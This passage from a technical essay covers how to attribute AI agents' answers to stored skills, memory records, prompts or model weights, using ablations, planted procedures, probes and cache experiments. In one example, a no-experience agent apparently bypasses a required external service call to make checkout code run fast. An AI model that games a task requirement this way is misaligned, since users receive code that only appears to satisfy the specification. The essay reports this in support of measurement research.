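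The main analysis covers 528 matched triples (88 tasks × 6 mixtures), each with one run per arm. The agent succeeded in 59.1% of runs with no experience, 55.9% with the workflow record and 61.9% with the skill.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Skill − workflow record | +6.06 | 0.76 to 11.36 |
| Skill − no experience | +2.84 | −2.27 to 7.95 |
| Workflow record − no experience | −3.22 | −8.14 to 2.08 |

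The skill beat the record, but there is no clear evidence that it beat having no experience. The intervals are probably too narrow. Runs with no experience don't depend on the mixture, so the same run appears in six triples, which the analysis treats as separate observations. The other two arms also repeat each task six times. Allowing for this repetition could widen the first interval enough to include zero.

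Distilling may not account for all of the 6.06 points. The researchers added the workflow record to the task instructions but put the skill in a file that the agent could open, so the two conditions differed in delivery as well as content. Delivering both as files would separate the two effects.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, found no average benefit from distilling experience into skills. Their agents worked through sequences of 100 tasks in law, finance and healthcare. Across two models, the average score was 0.469 when the agent started afresh on every task, 0.585 when it kept its earlier context and feedback, and 0.582 when it also kept a skill library. The two studies are compatible because Jiang and colleagues replaced the record with a skill, while Guan and colleagues added skills to a record the agent already had. Adding skills raised scores in five of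 six comparisons on tasks that required an exact answer, but lowered them in five of six on open-ended tasks.

### When stored experience does harm

One of the largest losses that Jiang and colleagues report came from an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2, with experience taken only from failed attempts:

| Source trajectories | No experience | Workflow record | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
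| Five failures | 59.4% | 28.4% | 51.6% |

The workflow record cut the success rate by more than half. Even when all five attempts had succeeded, the record lowered the rate to 44.5%, while the skill made from those successes raised it to 75.5%. One likely reason is that records preserve dead ends and long output. Across the matched runs, the agent ran out of time in 10.6% of runs with a record, 4.4% with a skill and 1.7% with no experience.

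For attribution, a drop in performance is as informative as a gain. A record that the agent ignored could not have lowered its score by 31 points, although the length of the text may explain part of the drop. The tester should therefore look for a change in either direction before concluding that a stored procedure had no influence.

### Guidance or missing knowledge

Jiang and colleagues had a language model compare the three runs in each triple and label what the skill contributed. It labelled 65.7% of the skill cases as procedural anchoring, meaning that the skill gave the agent a usable procedure, order of steps, checklist or verification plan. It labelled only 4.5% as knowledge injection, in which the skill supplied facts the agent lacked.

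In one task, the agent had to speed up a shop's checkout code without skipping a call to an outside service. With no stored experience, its code finished in 7 milliseconds, apparently by bypassing the service. With the workflow record, its code made the calls in an inefficient order and took 915 milliseconds, over the 800-millisecond limit. With the skill, the agent followed an instruction to start each dependent request as soon as the data it needed arrived, and its code finished in about 710 milliseconds and passed every test. The model surely knew how to write such code, so the skill contributed the order of the steps.

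The labels are weaker evidence of cause than this example suggests. The judge labelled 10.4% of the no-experience runs "skill-guided success", although the agents in those runs had no skill. In the skill arm, it gave that label to 61.6% of runs and credited the agent with succeeding on its own in only 0.2%, yet agents solved 59.1% of the same tasks without a skill. The judge apparently applied the label to runs that were consistent with the skill, whether or not the agent needed it. The 65.7% describes the kind of help skills seemed to give, and can't be read as the share of runs in which a skill changed the outcome.

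A better check is to give the agent another text that looks like a procedure. On 26 tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Jiang and colleagues compared five conditions:

| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No experience | 50.0% |
| A short plan written from the task instructions | 47.7% |
| A test-first template drawn from earlier work | 59.2% |
| The workflow record | 62.3% |
| The skill | 79.2% |

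The short plan works as a placebo because it has the form of a procedure but contains no experience. It didn't help, so merely having a checklist is not enough to explain the skill's 29-point gain.

### Abstraction or a near-duplicate

That gain could come from a stored solution, because the skill was distilled from earlier attempts at the task the agent then repeated. The researchers told the skill writer to leave out file paths and data specific to the task, but a general description of a working solution can still reveal much of it.

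*EngramBench* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to rule this out by requiring learning tasks and test tasks to share engineering problems but not solutions. In one learning task, a program crashes before it can record that a job is finished, and the agent has to make it recover without doing the job twice. A test task about relaying incident alerts requires similar recovery in a different system with no shared code. An agent could benefit there from having learned how to handle interrupted jobs, but not from copying its old code.

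The researchers distilled skills from 30 learning tasks and froze them before testing, so that the agent couldn't learn from the test tasks. They then ran GPT-5.5 on four of the benchmark's 13 test tasks, three times under each of four conditions:

| Skills available | Hidden test cases passed | Average coding time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 189 minutes |
| 20 skills | 51.3% | 84 minutes |
| 20 skills distilled after removing 70% of the history | 52.6% | 92 minutes |
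| 3 basic skills, with the core procedures removed | 48.4% | At least 191 minutes |

The gain in correctness was small and uneven. One task improved by 14.8 points, while another got 1.4 points worse. The difference in time was much larger and seems to have depended on the core procedures, because an agent with only basic skills (bottom row) was as slow as one with none. That comparison is exploratory, because the researchers designed it after seeing earlier results, and it also changed the number of skills. Caching may also account for some of the time saved. With the 20 skills, input tokens that missed the cache fell by 81%, while total tokens fell by only 20%.

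### Opening a skill and using it

An agent with a large library also has to find the right skill. Jiang and colleagues gave agents pools of 5 to 100 skills that always included the ones the benchmark designates for the task. They measured precision, the percentage of the skills an agent opened or invoked that were designated for the task.

When the number of available skills rose from 5 to 100, average precision fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success hardly changed, going from 36.4% to 39.3%. With 100 skills, the agents still opened between 54% and 74% of the designated files, but they also opened many others.

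Jiang and colleagues conclude that loading the designated skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The figures show most directly that it isn't sufficient, because agents opened designated skills more often than they solved tasks. The best evidence that it isn't necessary is that agents in the no-experience arm of the main experiment solved about half of the selected tasks from the same benchmark without any skill. A log entry showing that an agent opened SKILL.md is therefore evidence only that the skill was delivered.

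A tester can avoid the retrieval problem by assigning the skills in advance, as *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) does with AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks. In the benchmark's simplest test, a model receives no skill, a handcrafted skill or one written by a language model, then answers in a single call without tools. Skills raised the share of fully solved tasks by an average of 2.8 percentage points across 13 models.

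That figure uses whichever of the two skills scored higher, which exaggerates the benefit. If neither skill had any effect and each score had an independent random error of about 2 points, picking the higher score would still produce an apparent gain of about 1.1 points. Some results were also clearly negative. GPT-5.4 Mini solved 60.0% of the infrastructure tasks with no skill, 43.7% with the handcrafted skill and 48.7% with the generated one.

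Belikova and colleagues also moved skills between jobs. A PDF-handling skill refined on project managers' tasks improved results on such tasks by 11.7 points, and a version refined on data scientists' tasks improved results on theirs by 6.2. Swapping the two versions lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Because both versions cover the same subject, swapping them is a stricter control than using an unrelated skill.

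### The right procedure at the wrong moment

COUNTERMEM, a memory system for agents, makes a similar swap at the level of single decisions. Each stored correction contains the failed action, an edited action that did better when the system checked it, and the conditions under which the correction applies. For instance, an agent asked to find people aged at least 18 may write a database query for ages above 18. The stored correction changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" and applies when a request includes the boundary.

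Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, compared three ways of assigning corrections to decisions. They used two common agent designs, ReAct, which alternates between actions and feedback, and Reflexion, which also writes notes on its failures. The figures are changes in points from a version that retrieved nothing:

| Corrections offered | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | +0.6 | +0.4 |
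| Shuffled between decisions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Matched to the decision | +18.5 | +8.2 |

All three arms included genuine corrections, so having useful procedures in the store doesn't explain the gain. The agent needed the procedure that fitted its current decision.

In the shuffled arm, success fell by only about one point, but the agents changed their action 0.21 times per retrieved record, and harmful changes made up 0.17 of that 0.21. With matched records, they made 0.29 changes per record, of which 0.03 were harmful. A tester who looked only at the success rate could wrongly conclude that the agents had ignored the shuffled records.

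Pu and colleagues also used look-alike tasks, where a familiar correction is wrong. For example, a request for people strictly above 18 needs the original "greater than". The rate of harmful memory use on these tasks was 11.8%, and it rose to 34.2% when the researchers deleted the stored conditions. These tasks help with attribution because an agent that makes a stored correction where it doesn't belong probably took it from the record.

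### Tracing a single step

These comparisons measure the effect of stored experience over many runs. *CoReMem* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the individual steps that came from a memory. Its agent works on a series of problems in the same code repository and writes a short note after each one for the next session. The note consists mainly of anchors, which are references to places in the code and commands for running or testing it.

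Their rule attributes a step to the memory if the agent's message contains an anchor that meets three conditions:

1. The anchor is in the memory.
2. It has not appeared earlier in the session, apart from in the memory itself.
3. Sibling sessions, which attempt the same task without the memory, don't reach it within their first eight steps.

If the note names a file and the siblings open that file at step three, the agent gets no credit for opening it, because it would soon have done so anyway. The researchers applied the rule to 288 sessions of a model they had trained to use such notes, and ran the same scoring on two controls:

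| Session | Steps attributed to the memory |
|---|---|
| With its own memory | 3.46% |
| Without a memory, scored against the one it would have received | 1.61% |
| With a misplaced memory from another repository | 1.05% |

No step in a memory-free session can have come from the memory, so the 1.61% consists entirely of false positives. In 10,000 steps with a real memory, the rule would flag 346, and we would expect about 161 of those to be coincidences. We can conclude that the memory influenced some of the agent's steps, but the remaining 185 are only 53% of those flagged, so any one flagged step is only slightly more likely than not to have come from the memory. This estimate assumes that coincidences are equally common with and without a memory.

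The misplaced memories give a lower rate, probably because file names from another repository rarely appear. They are a less reliable baseline because an agent may actually have followed the wrong note.

The count also depends on the third condition. In an earlier set of sessions, the rule flagged 5.5% of steps without that condition, 1.9% when the condition covered the siblings' first eight steps, and 0.65% when it covered their whole sessions. Li and colleagues also compared the probability of each message with and without the memory in the prompt, but in a pilot of 36 sessions this method did no better than chance (AUC 0.506).

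A claim about one step needs the same repeated runs as a claim about one answer. The tester can restore the session to the moment before the step and continue it many times with and without the memory. Whether the step helped is a separate question, which Li and colleagues answer only for whole sessions. Before training, the model resolved 23.4% of tasks with its own notes and 21.3% without them, and the notes reduced the number of steps from 35.3 to 32.6. Misplaced notes left the number of steps almost unchanged.

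### Planting a procedure

Coincidences are common in CoReMem's data because agents have good reasons to open the relevant file and run the relevant test. A tester can largely avoid them by adding to the stored skill a harmless, arbitrary step that appears nowhere else.

Suppose an agent has to check the Orvane Reading Room's catalogue for duplicates, missing dates, empty titles, broken links and stray characters. The five checks don't affect each other, so any of the 120 possible orders works equally well. The skill can prescribe one that the agent would be unlikely to choose. Unlike the booking format planted in a skill file earlier, the order is something the agent carries out, and the tester reads it from the log of actions. The test could run as follows:

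1. Run the task at least 20 times with no skill and note the order of the checks. Agents have habits, so some orders will be much more common than 1 in 120.
2. Pick two orders that never occurred, A and B.
3. Write two copies of the skill that differ only in the order they prescribe.
4. Run each copy 20 times in new sessions, mixed at random with more runs that have no skill.

The results might look like this:

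| Arm | Order A | Order B | Another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Skill with order A | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Skill with order B | 0 | 16 | 4 |

Here the skill clearly determined the order. Each copy is a control for the other, because both have the same length, subject and style. A further arm could give the agent the raw record of a session that used order A, to test whether the agent picks up a procedure from an example as readily as from an instruction.

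The planted step must not delete anything, contact anyone or affect the score. It should also look reasonable, because an agent may skip a step that seems pointless or distrust one that seems odd. If the planted order doesn't appear, the tester should check whether the skill's text reached the model. Even if it did, the agent may have skipped the arbitrary part and used the rest.

An agent that follows the planted order may have taken only the order from the skill and already known how to carry out each check, so the order alone doesn't show that the skill supplied the rest. To find out whether the agent needed the skill's instructions for the checks, the tester can remove them and keep the planted order. If the agent still follows the order and succeeds as often as before, it didn't need those instructions.

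As with planted facts, each round needs a new order of steps. If an order keeps appearing after the tester uninstalls the skill, this suggests that a copy survives in a saved trajectory or, if someone has since trained the model on runs that used the skill, in its weights.

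## Evidence from inside the model and from its own report

Ablations and planted steps identify a source by changing the output. When a travel guide and the weights both give 1889, removing the guide may not change the output. It may still change the computation behind the answer, so a tester who can read the model's internal states can look for a difference there.

Testing from inside the model requires a separate detector for each model and access to its weights, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release for their leading models. This is worthwhile when the tester runs an open model and the possible sources give the same answer. If they give different answers, or only one of them has the answer, repeated runs take less work and are easier to interpret. Anyone can also ask a model where its answer came from, and experiments on the KV cache have shown what such a report depends on.

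### Hidden states and linear probes

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token it processes, called the hidden state, and each layer updates the list. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Each layer computes a token's key and value from that token's hidden state, and the state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read one property from a hidden state. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability:

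p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a state has only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.6, with a constant of 0.2. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the probability is about 0.77. If the property is that the answer came from the prompt, the probe labels the answer contextual.

To train the probe, the tester collects states with known labels and adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities match the labels. The tester then measures accuracy on examples not used in training. Closely related examples must stay on the same side of this split. States from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides its questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four.

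A successful probe shows that the model's states contain the information, but *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the model may not use it.

### Training a probe on answers with one source

A source probe needs training examples whose source the tester already knows. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) used prompts that contradict the model's knowledge, so the answer shows which source the model used. A probe trained this way may learn how the model handles contradictions, which would not help identify the source when the prompt and the model's knowledge agree.

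Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided contradictions by building prompts that leave only one source available. Their dataset, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. For each model, they proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini picks up to three names from each passage.
2. The model gets three chances to produce each name without seeing it: in a dialogue where one speaker has forgotten it, in answer to a direct question, and as the continuation of the passage. One question asks who was king of England during the Battle of Evesham. If any attempt produces "Henry III", the name counts as known, and otherwise as unknown.
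3. If the name is known, GPT-4o-mini deletes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If it is unknown, the name stays in the passage and GPT-4o-mini deletes a different one, so that both kinds of passage have something missing.
4. GPT-4o-mini adds an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and the model completes it. The researchers record the hidden states at the first token of the answer and at the last token of the name.

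This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers kept all the examples from one article on the same side of the split. Their macro-F1 scores were:

| Probe | First token of the answer | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Linear, weighted mix of layers | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
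| Small neural network, weighted mix of layers | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Some examples labeled "contextual" may have had two sources, because three failed attempts don't prove that the name is missing from the weights.

Brink and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the passages alone, without any hidden states. These scored 0.65 to 0.67, where guessing would score about 0.5, so the wording partly predicts the label. Passages about known names more often mention countries and nationalities, while those about unknown names more often contain phrases such as "born in". The probe may use such cues too, but they can't account for most of its performance. The text classifiers weren't given the answer, though, so they couldn't use the most obvious cue, which is whether the answer appears in the prompt.

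The probe also worked on two other question sets, SQuAD and WebQuestions, without further training, with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.99. Each SQuAD question comes with a passage that contains the answer, and the researchers removed questions the model could answer without it, so every answer should be labeled "contextual". WebQuestions has no passages, so every answer there should be labeled "parametric". This is an easy test, because a rule that only checked for a passage would get every label right.

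The method is cheap once the pipeline exists. Brink and colleagues paid $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees to add a third model, and each model takes up to about ten hours on one graphics processor. The tester has to repeat this work whenever the model changes.

### Does the probe detect use or availability?

In AttriWiki, the prompt contains the answer only in contextual examples, and the model already knows the answer only in parametric ones. A probe could therefore get every label right by detecting what the model knows, what the prompt supplies, or which source the model used. When the model knows the answer and the prompt also supplies it, as with the Eiffel Tower and the travel guide, the probe's label depends on which of these it detects.

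Brink and colleagues ran three further tests on questions that the model could answer without a passage:

| Passage in the prompt | Result for the linear probe | Explanation it argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 92% of answers labelled parametric | The probe only checks whether there is a passage |
| Unrelated, but containing the words of the answer | 72% accuracy | The probe only checks whether the answer's words appear |
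| Answers the question | 87.1% of answers labelled contextual | The probe only checks whether the model knows the fact |

In the second test, the small neural network's accuracy fell to 54%, so it had apparently learned to match words. The simpler linear probe is the safer choice even though it scored slightly lower on AttriWiki.

Brink and colleagues interpret the last row as a preference for the prompt when both sources are sufficient. But nobody knows which source the model used in those runs, so the probe's labels can't be checked. A probe that detected whether the prompt supports the answer would also label most of those runs contextual and pass the other two tests. The 87.1% therefore doesn't measure the share of answers that came from the prompt.

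They also tested the probe on prompts containing a false statement, where both sources are available and the answer shows which one the model used. Macro-F1 was 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the 2024 probe. Results varied by subject, and for Mistral the score was 0.84 on geographic facts but 0.37 on corporate ones, which are rare in AttriWiki. This test doesn't isolate use either, because only answers taken from the false statement appear in the prompt.

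The best evidence that the probe tracks which source the model used, rather than which sources were available, comes from the model's mistakes. The researchers paired known facts with unrelated passages. None of these passages was supposed to support the answer, so availability was roughly the same in every run. Yet the error rate was up to about 70% higher when the probe labelled an answer contextual, as we would expect if the unrelated passage had misled the model in those runs. This is good evidence that the labels are informative when a passage misleads the model, but we can't tell from it how accurate they are when the passage and the weights agree.

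### Comparing states with and without a document

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare a model's states with and without a document. They call the method Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), after the psychological study of how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined.

The model continues the beginning of a passage twice, first with the whole passage in its prompt and then without it. At each of several layers (10 to 23 in the main results), the researchers subtract the second run's hidden state from the first run's and measure the difference's length along a chosen direction. If each state had only two numbers, a difference of (3, 1) along the direction (0.8, 0.6) would give 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. The researchers then train a classifier to predict from these lengths whether the passage was in the model's training data.

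CRM reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance) across nine models, each tested on 250 Wikipedia passages. Tests based on how well the model predicts the passage reached only 0.55 to 0.60. The figures depend on the settings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper gives 0.78 in its main comparison and 0.96 in a later one on the same task. A variant that used the training-data labels to choose the direction scored 0.97 to 0.98 on three models, but the 100 passages used to choose the direction were also among the 250 test passages, which may have inflated those scores.

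CRM is a kind of membership test, and Yu and colleagues state that it doesn't certify which source produced an answer. A model may answer from a passage in its prompt even if it also trained on that passage.

It is also unclear how well CRM detects membership. According to the paper, the passages labelled as training data date from before 20 March 2017 and the others from after 1 February 2018. The same kind of date gap inflated the results of some earlier membership tests. The labels may also be wrong. Meta gives Llama 3.1's knowledge cutoff as December 2023, so the model could have trained on many pages from both groups. In that case, the classifier would have learned to separate older pages from newer ones.

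Yu and colleagues replaced the newer passages with others closer in topic to the older ones. The AUC changed by less than 0.06 on three models, so broad differences in topic don't explain the result. But the replacements were also newer than the older passages, so the dates could still explain some of the result. A classifier trained only on the words of the passages, like the one Brink and colleagues used, would help show how much.

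On another benchmark, MIMIR, CRM fell to chance, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of documents coming from different collections, which mixes up membership with origin. This explanation is unconvincing because a difference in origin should normally make the groups easier to tell apart. CRM could also have fallen to chance because the earlier scores depended on dates and MIMIR's groups don't differ in date, or because the models had trained on both groups or neither.

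For a particular fact, a closed-book question is more useful than CRM because it tests directly whether the weights can supply the answer.

### Attention heads that serve the prompt and the weights

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, each of which separately draws information from earlier tokens. If some heads mainly carry information from the prompt and others mainly supply information stored in the weights, a tester could switch off one group and see whether the model still gives the same answer.

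*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified attention heads that copy from the prompt, called retrieval heads. To find them, researchers place a sentence containing the answer in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model about it. A head counts as copying a token if, while the model writes that token, the head attends most strongly to the same token in the hidden sentence. The head's score is the share of the answer's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies six of eight tokens scores 0.75. Retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026).

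This score rewards exact copying, so it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes. Other ways of finding the heads that handle context give different lists. In one small Llama model, *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) found that only 5 of the top 20 "contextual heads" were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. The active heads may also change as the model writes, so *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies them again at each step.

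Strong attention to a passage is not proof of use in any case, because heads often attend heavily to tokens that contribute little, such as the first token of the prompt. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, instead trace the answer's score backwards through the network to estimate how much each head contributed. They do this once for answers that follow a false passage and once for correct closed-book answers, then compute for each head:

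difference = average contribution with the false passage − average contribution closed-book

The 100 heads with the highest values are called "in-context heads", and the 100 with the lowest are called "parametric heads". Together they make up perhaps a quarter of the model's heads. In Llama 3.1, removing in-context heads lowered performance on questions with a passage, and removing parametric heads lowered it on closed-book questions. The drops ranged from 14% to 64% with 20 heads removed and from 44% to 69% with 100. Removing random heads had little effect. Heads identified on one set of questions also mattered on another, which suggests they serve a general function.

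This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the computation and the answers changed. But as is usual with ablations, an answer that both sources can supply may stay the same when either group of heads is removed. The researchers also chose the heads using closed-book questions and conflicts between the sources, and the model may rely on different heads when the sources agree. They call their own attempt to trace an answer's source preliminary.

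The feed-forward network that follows the attention heads in each layer can also provide evidence. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses a Parametric Knowledge Score, which measures how much this network changes the next-word probabilities implied by the hidden state. A high score is an indirect sign that the model recalled the answer from its weights, since these networks also have other functions.

### What a model's source report depends on

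Afendulev and colleagues studied what happens when a model has answered a question and the user then asks where the answer came from. They considered three hypotheses:

| How the model might produce its report | What should change the report |
|---|---|
| It consults the document again | Editing the document after the answer |
| It compares the answer with its own knowledge | Changing the answer, but not the cached state of the same words |
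| It uses a trace left in the cache while it was answering | Changing the cached state of the question and answer |

The experiment started with 155 candidate facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors, and used four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each fact had several one-sentence documents. For the capital of France, one document gives the answer as Paris, another gives it as Tokyo, another gives the capital of Canada, and another mentions snow on the hills. All the documents for a fact had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy cached keys and values from one run to the same positions in another.

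After answering, the model had to label the source of its answer as "context" or "knowledge". It normally output "context" when the document gave a capital for France and "knowledge" when it didn't.

The researchers first edited the document's part of the cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. When a model had read "Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo", they replaced the document with one about Canada. The model could quote the new document but still reported "context". In the opposite test, a model answered "Paris" after reading an irrelevant document, and the researchers then replaced that document with one that gave Paris as the capital. The model still reported "knowledge". These edits changed no eligible report on any of the four models.

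The researchers then took two runs in which the model read different documents but gave the same answer, "Paris". The question and answer had the same words in both runs but different cached keys and values. When the researchers copied the question-and-answer cache from one run to the other, the model's report always matched the run the cache came from. For example, a model whose document was about snow now reported "context". Copying the cache from a run with the same kind of document did not change the report.

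The results were nearly the same with Wikipedia paragraphs in place of single sentences. Copying the cache changed 97 to 100% of reports, and editing the document changed at most 2%.

These results support the third hypothesis. They rule out the first two only as complete explanations, because the document and the model's knowledge both help shape the cached state.

The researchers also found a direction in the cached values that separates runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one. On the two smaller models, moving the values along this direction after the answer reversed 98.9 to 100% of reports at a fixed strength, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. When the models were given a false document and told to follow it, a similar change made during answering switched 71% of one model's answers and 51% of the other's to the fact in the weights.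 The cached state that determines the report is therefore connected to the choice of source, though the effect on answers was weaker.

### Why the reports may still be inaccurate

The study doesn't measure how often source reports are right. Before making any edits, the researchers discarded runs in which the answer or the report differed from what they expected for that document. Between 92 and 100% of runs passed this filter, except when one model was given irrelevant documents. Only 81 to 82% of those runs passed, mainly because the model refused to answer. Measuring the effect of an edit requires each run to start from a known report, but the filter also removes the mistaken reports that a study of accuracy would need to count.

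The expected report is also not always true. If the document says Tokyo and the model answers "Tokyo", the answer must have come from the document. If the document is about snow and the model answers "Paris", it must have come from the weights. But if the document says Paris, either source could have supplied the answer. The researchers expected the model to report "context" in that case, and a model that reported "context" whenever it had a relevant document would pass the filter every time.

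As with the AttriWiki probe, the trace may therefore record that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues leave this open, though one of their results seems to favour availability. On three of the four models, copying only the question's cache changed 75 to 100% of reports, while copying only the answer's cache changed at most 3%. The model computes the question's cached state before it writes the answer, so most of what determined the report was present before the answer was written. This isn't conclusive, because the model may also have selected a source by then.

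### Asking a model where its answer came from

A tester should use the assistant's report of its source to decide which source to remove first, then base the conclusion on what happens after the removal. If the assistant says that a date came from a saved note, the tester can check the request log to see whether the note was in the prompt. The report is wrong if the note wasn't there, but even if it was, the tester still needs to remove it and see whether the answer changes.

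Questions whose answers have a known source show how far to trust a particular model's reports. The tester can put 50 planted facts in documents and ask about each one, then ask 50 questions that the model can answer closed-book, each with an unrelated document. If the model names the right source for 48 of the first group and 47 of the second, its reports are reliable when only one source holds the answer, but they may still be unreliable when two do. A probe is worth calibrating the same way, with material similar to the answers under investigation.

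The tester should ask about the source in the same conversation, with all the original text in place. Some software removes retrieved pages before the next turn. If the model then has to reprocess the conversation, it computes new states for the question and answer without the page, and it may report "knowledge" for an answer it copied from the page. Editing a document and resending the conversation also makes the model recompute these states, so it does not repeat the experiment, which kept the old question-and-answer cache.

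The wording of the source question also needs testing. Afendulev and colleagues used one wording and allowed two replies, but an assistant may also have a search tool, a memory store and skills. A model that can tell its prompt from its weights may not be able to tell a retrieved page from a saved note, since both normally reach it as text in the prompt.

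## Answers with more than one source

If the weights and a travel guide can each supply the date the Eiffel Tower opened, the answer may have no single source. Other answers need two sources together, because a page supplies one premise and the weights supply another. In both cases, a tester can still be more precise than saying the answer came partly from each.

### The arithmetic of overlap

A researcher who can train a model can compare different weights as well as different prompts. She tests the model before and after it learns a set of facts, each time without and with a document that states them. Here are some invented accuracies:

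| | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the facts | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| After learning the facts | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Removing the document reduces performance by 0.75 before the model learns the facts and by 0.05 afterwards. The document is equally informative in both cases, but the trained model can answer almost as well without it. The scores that fell after fine-tuning in the WMDP-Cyber++ experiment fit the same pattern.

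The interaction measures how far the joint effect of two sources departs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = both − document only − weights only + neither = 0.90 − 0.80 − 0.85 + 0.05 = −0.70

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) applies an averaged version of this formula to the inputs of robot-control models, and treats a negative value as consistent with redundancy or with one input suppressing another. In the example above, the model does better with both sources than with either alone, so redundancy is the natural reading. If it had scored only 0.60 with both, the interaction would have been −1.00 and the sources would clearly have been interfering with each other. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so even a perfect score with both sources would have given −0.60 instead of −0.70.

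An interaction of zero doesn't prove that the sources don't overlap. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a method that divides the information two sources carry about a target into four parts: one unique to each source, a redundant part that both hold, and a synergistic part that appears only when both are present. The interaction behaves like synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel out.

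Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions with the document alone, 20 with its weights alone, 40 with both and 0 with neither. The document may be enough for one set of 20 questions and the weights for another, or each may be enough for the same 20 while a further 20 require both. The interaction is zero in either case, so only the results for individual questions can distinguish them.

In the first example, the model answers 80% of the questions correctly from the document alone, 85% from the weights alone and 90% with both. If adding a source never makes a right answer wrong, the 90% includes every question that the model gets right from either source, so the two groups must overlap. Between 75% and 80% of the questions can therefore be answered from either source alone, including any that the model gets right with neither. The question-by-question results give the exact percentage, which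 is the most useful figure to report.

### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, used earlier to score passages in a prompt, can also divide the total gain of 0.85 between the sources, by averaging what each one adds over the two possible orders. If the document comes first, it adds 0.75 and the weights then add 0.10. If the weights come first, they add 0.80 and the document then adds 0.05. The average is 0.40 for the document and 0.45 for the weights.

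According to *Shapley Context Pruning*, no other method satisfies all four of these conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total gain.
- **Symmetry:** two sources that always make the same difference get the same score.
- **Dummy player:** a source that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the tester adds two performance measures together, each source's scores on them add up too.

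These are rules for dividing credit, and no experiment on the model can confirm them. The document adds 0.05 that the weights can't replace, the weights add 0.10 that the document can't, and the remaining 0.70 is shared. The Shapley value gives each source half of the shared part. That treats both orders of adding the sources as equally relevant, although a deployed model always learned its facts before it saw the document. Someone deciding whether to keep supplying the document to the trained model needs the 0.05 it adds to the weights, rather than its Shapley value of 0.40.

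The shares also depend on how the tester lists the sources. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent doesn't lower the score, while dividing the points equally gives each agent about 4.7. If the three sources are instead the weights, a document and a saved note, equal division gives the weights a third of the credit, or half if the tester counts the document and the note together as "text in the prompt".

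Equal Shapley values can even describe opposite situations:

| | Neither | Document only | Weights only | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.90 |
| The answer needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | +0.90 |

A different convention gives these two rows different values. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a degree of responsibility equal to 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. If she wins 6–5, each supporter's is 1. By this measure, each source has a responsibility of 1/2 when either is enough, and 1 when the answer needs both. The degrees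 don't have to add up to 1, so they are not shares of a total.

A tester who reports Shapley values should therefore also report the four accuracies and the interaction. Some evidence suggests that interactions can reveal overlap. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a related index, averaged over many combinations of words, scored a macro-F1 of 0.901 on text with planted redundant evidence. The test did not support using the index to identify evidence that is unique or that works only in combination.

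### Overdetermination and pre-emption

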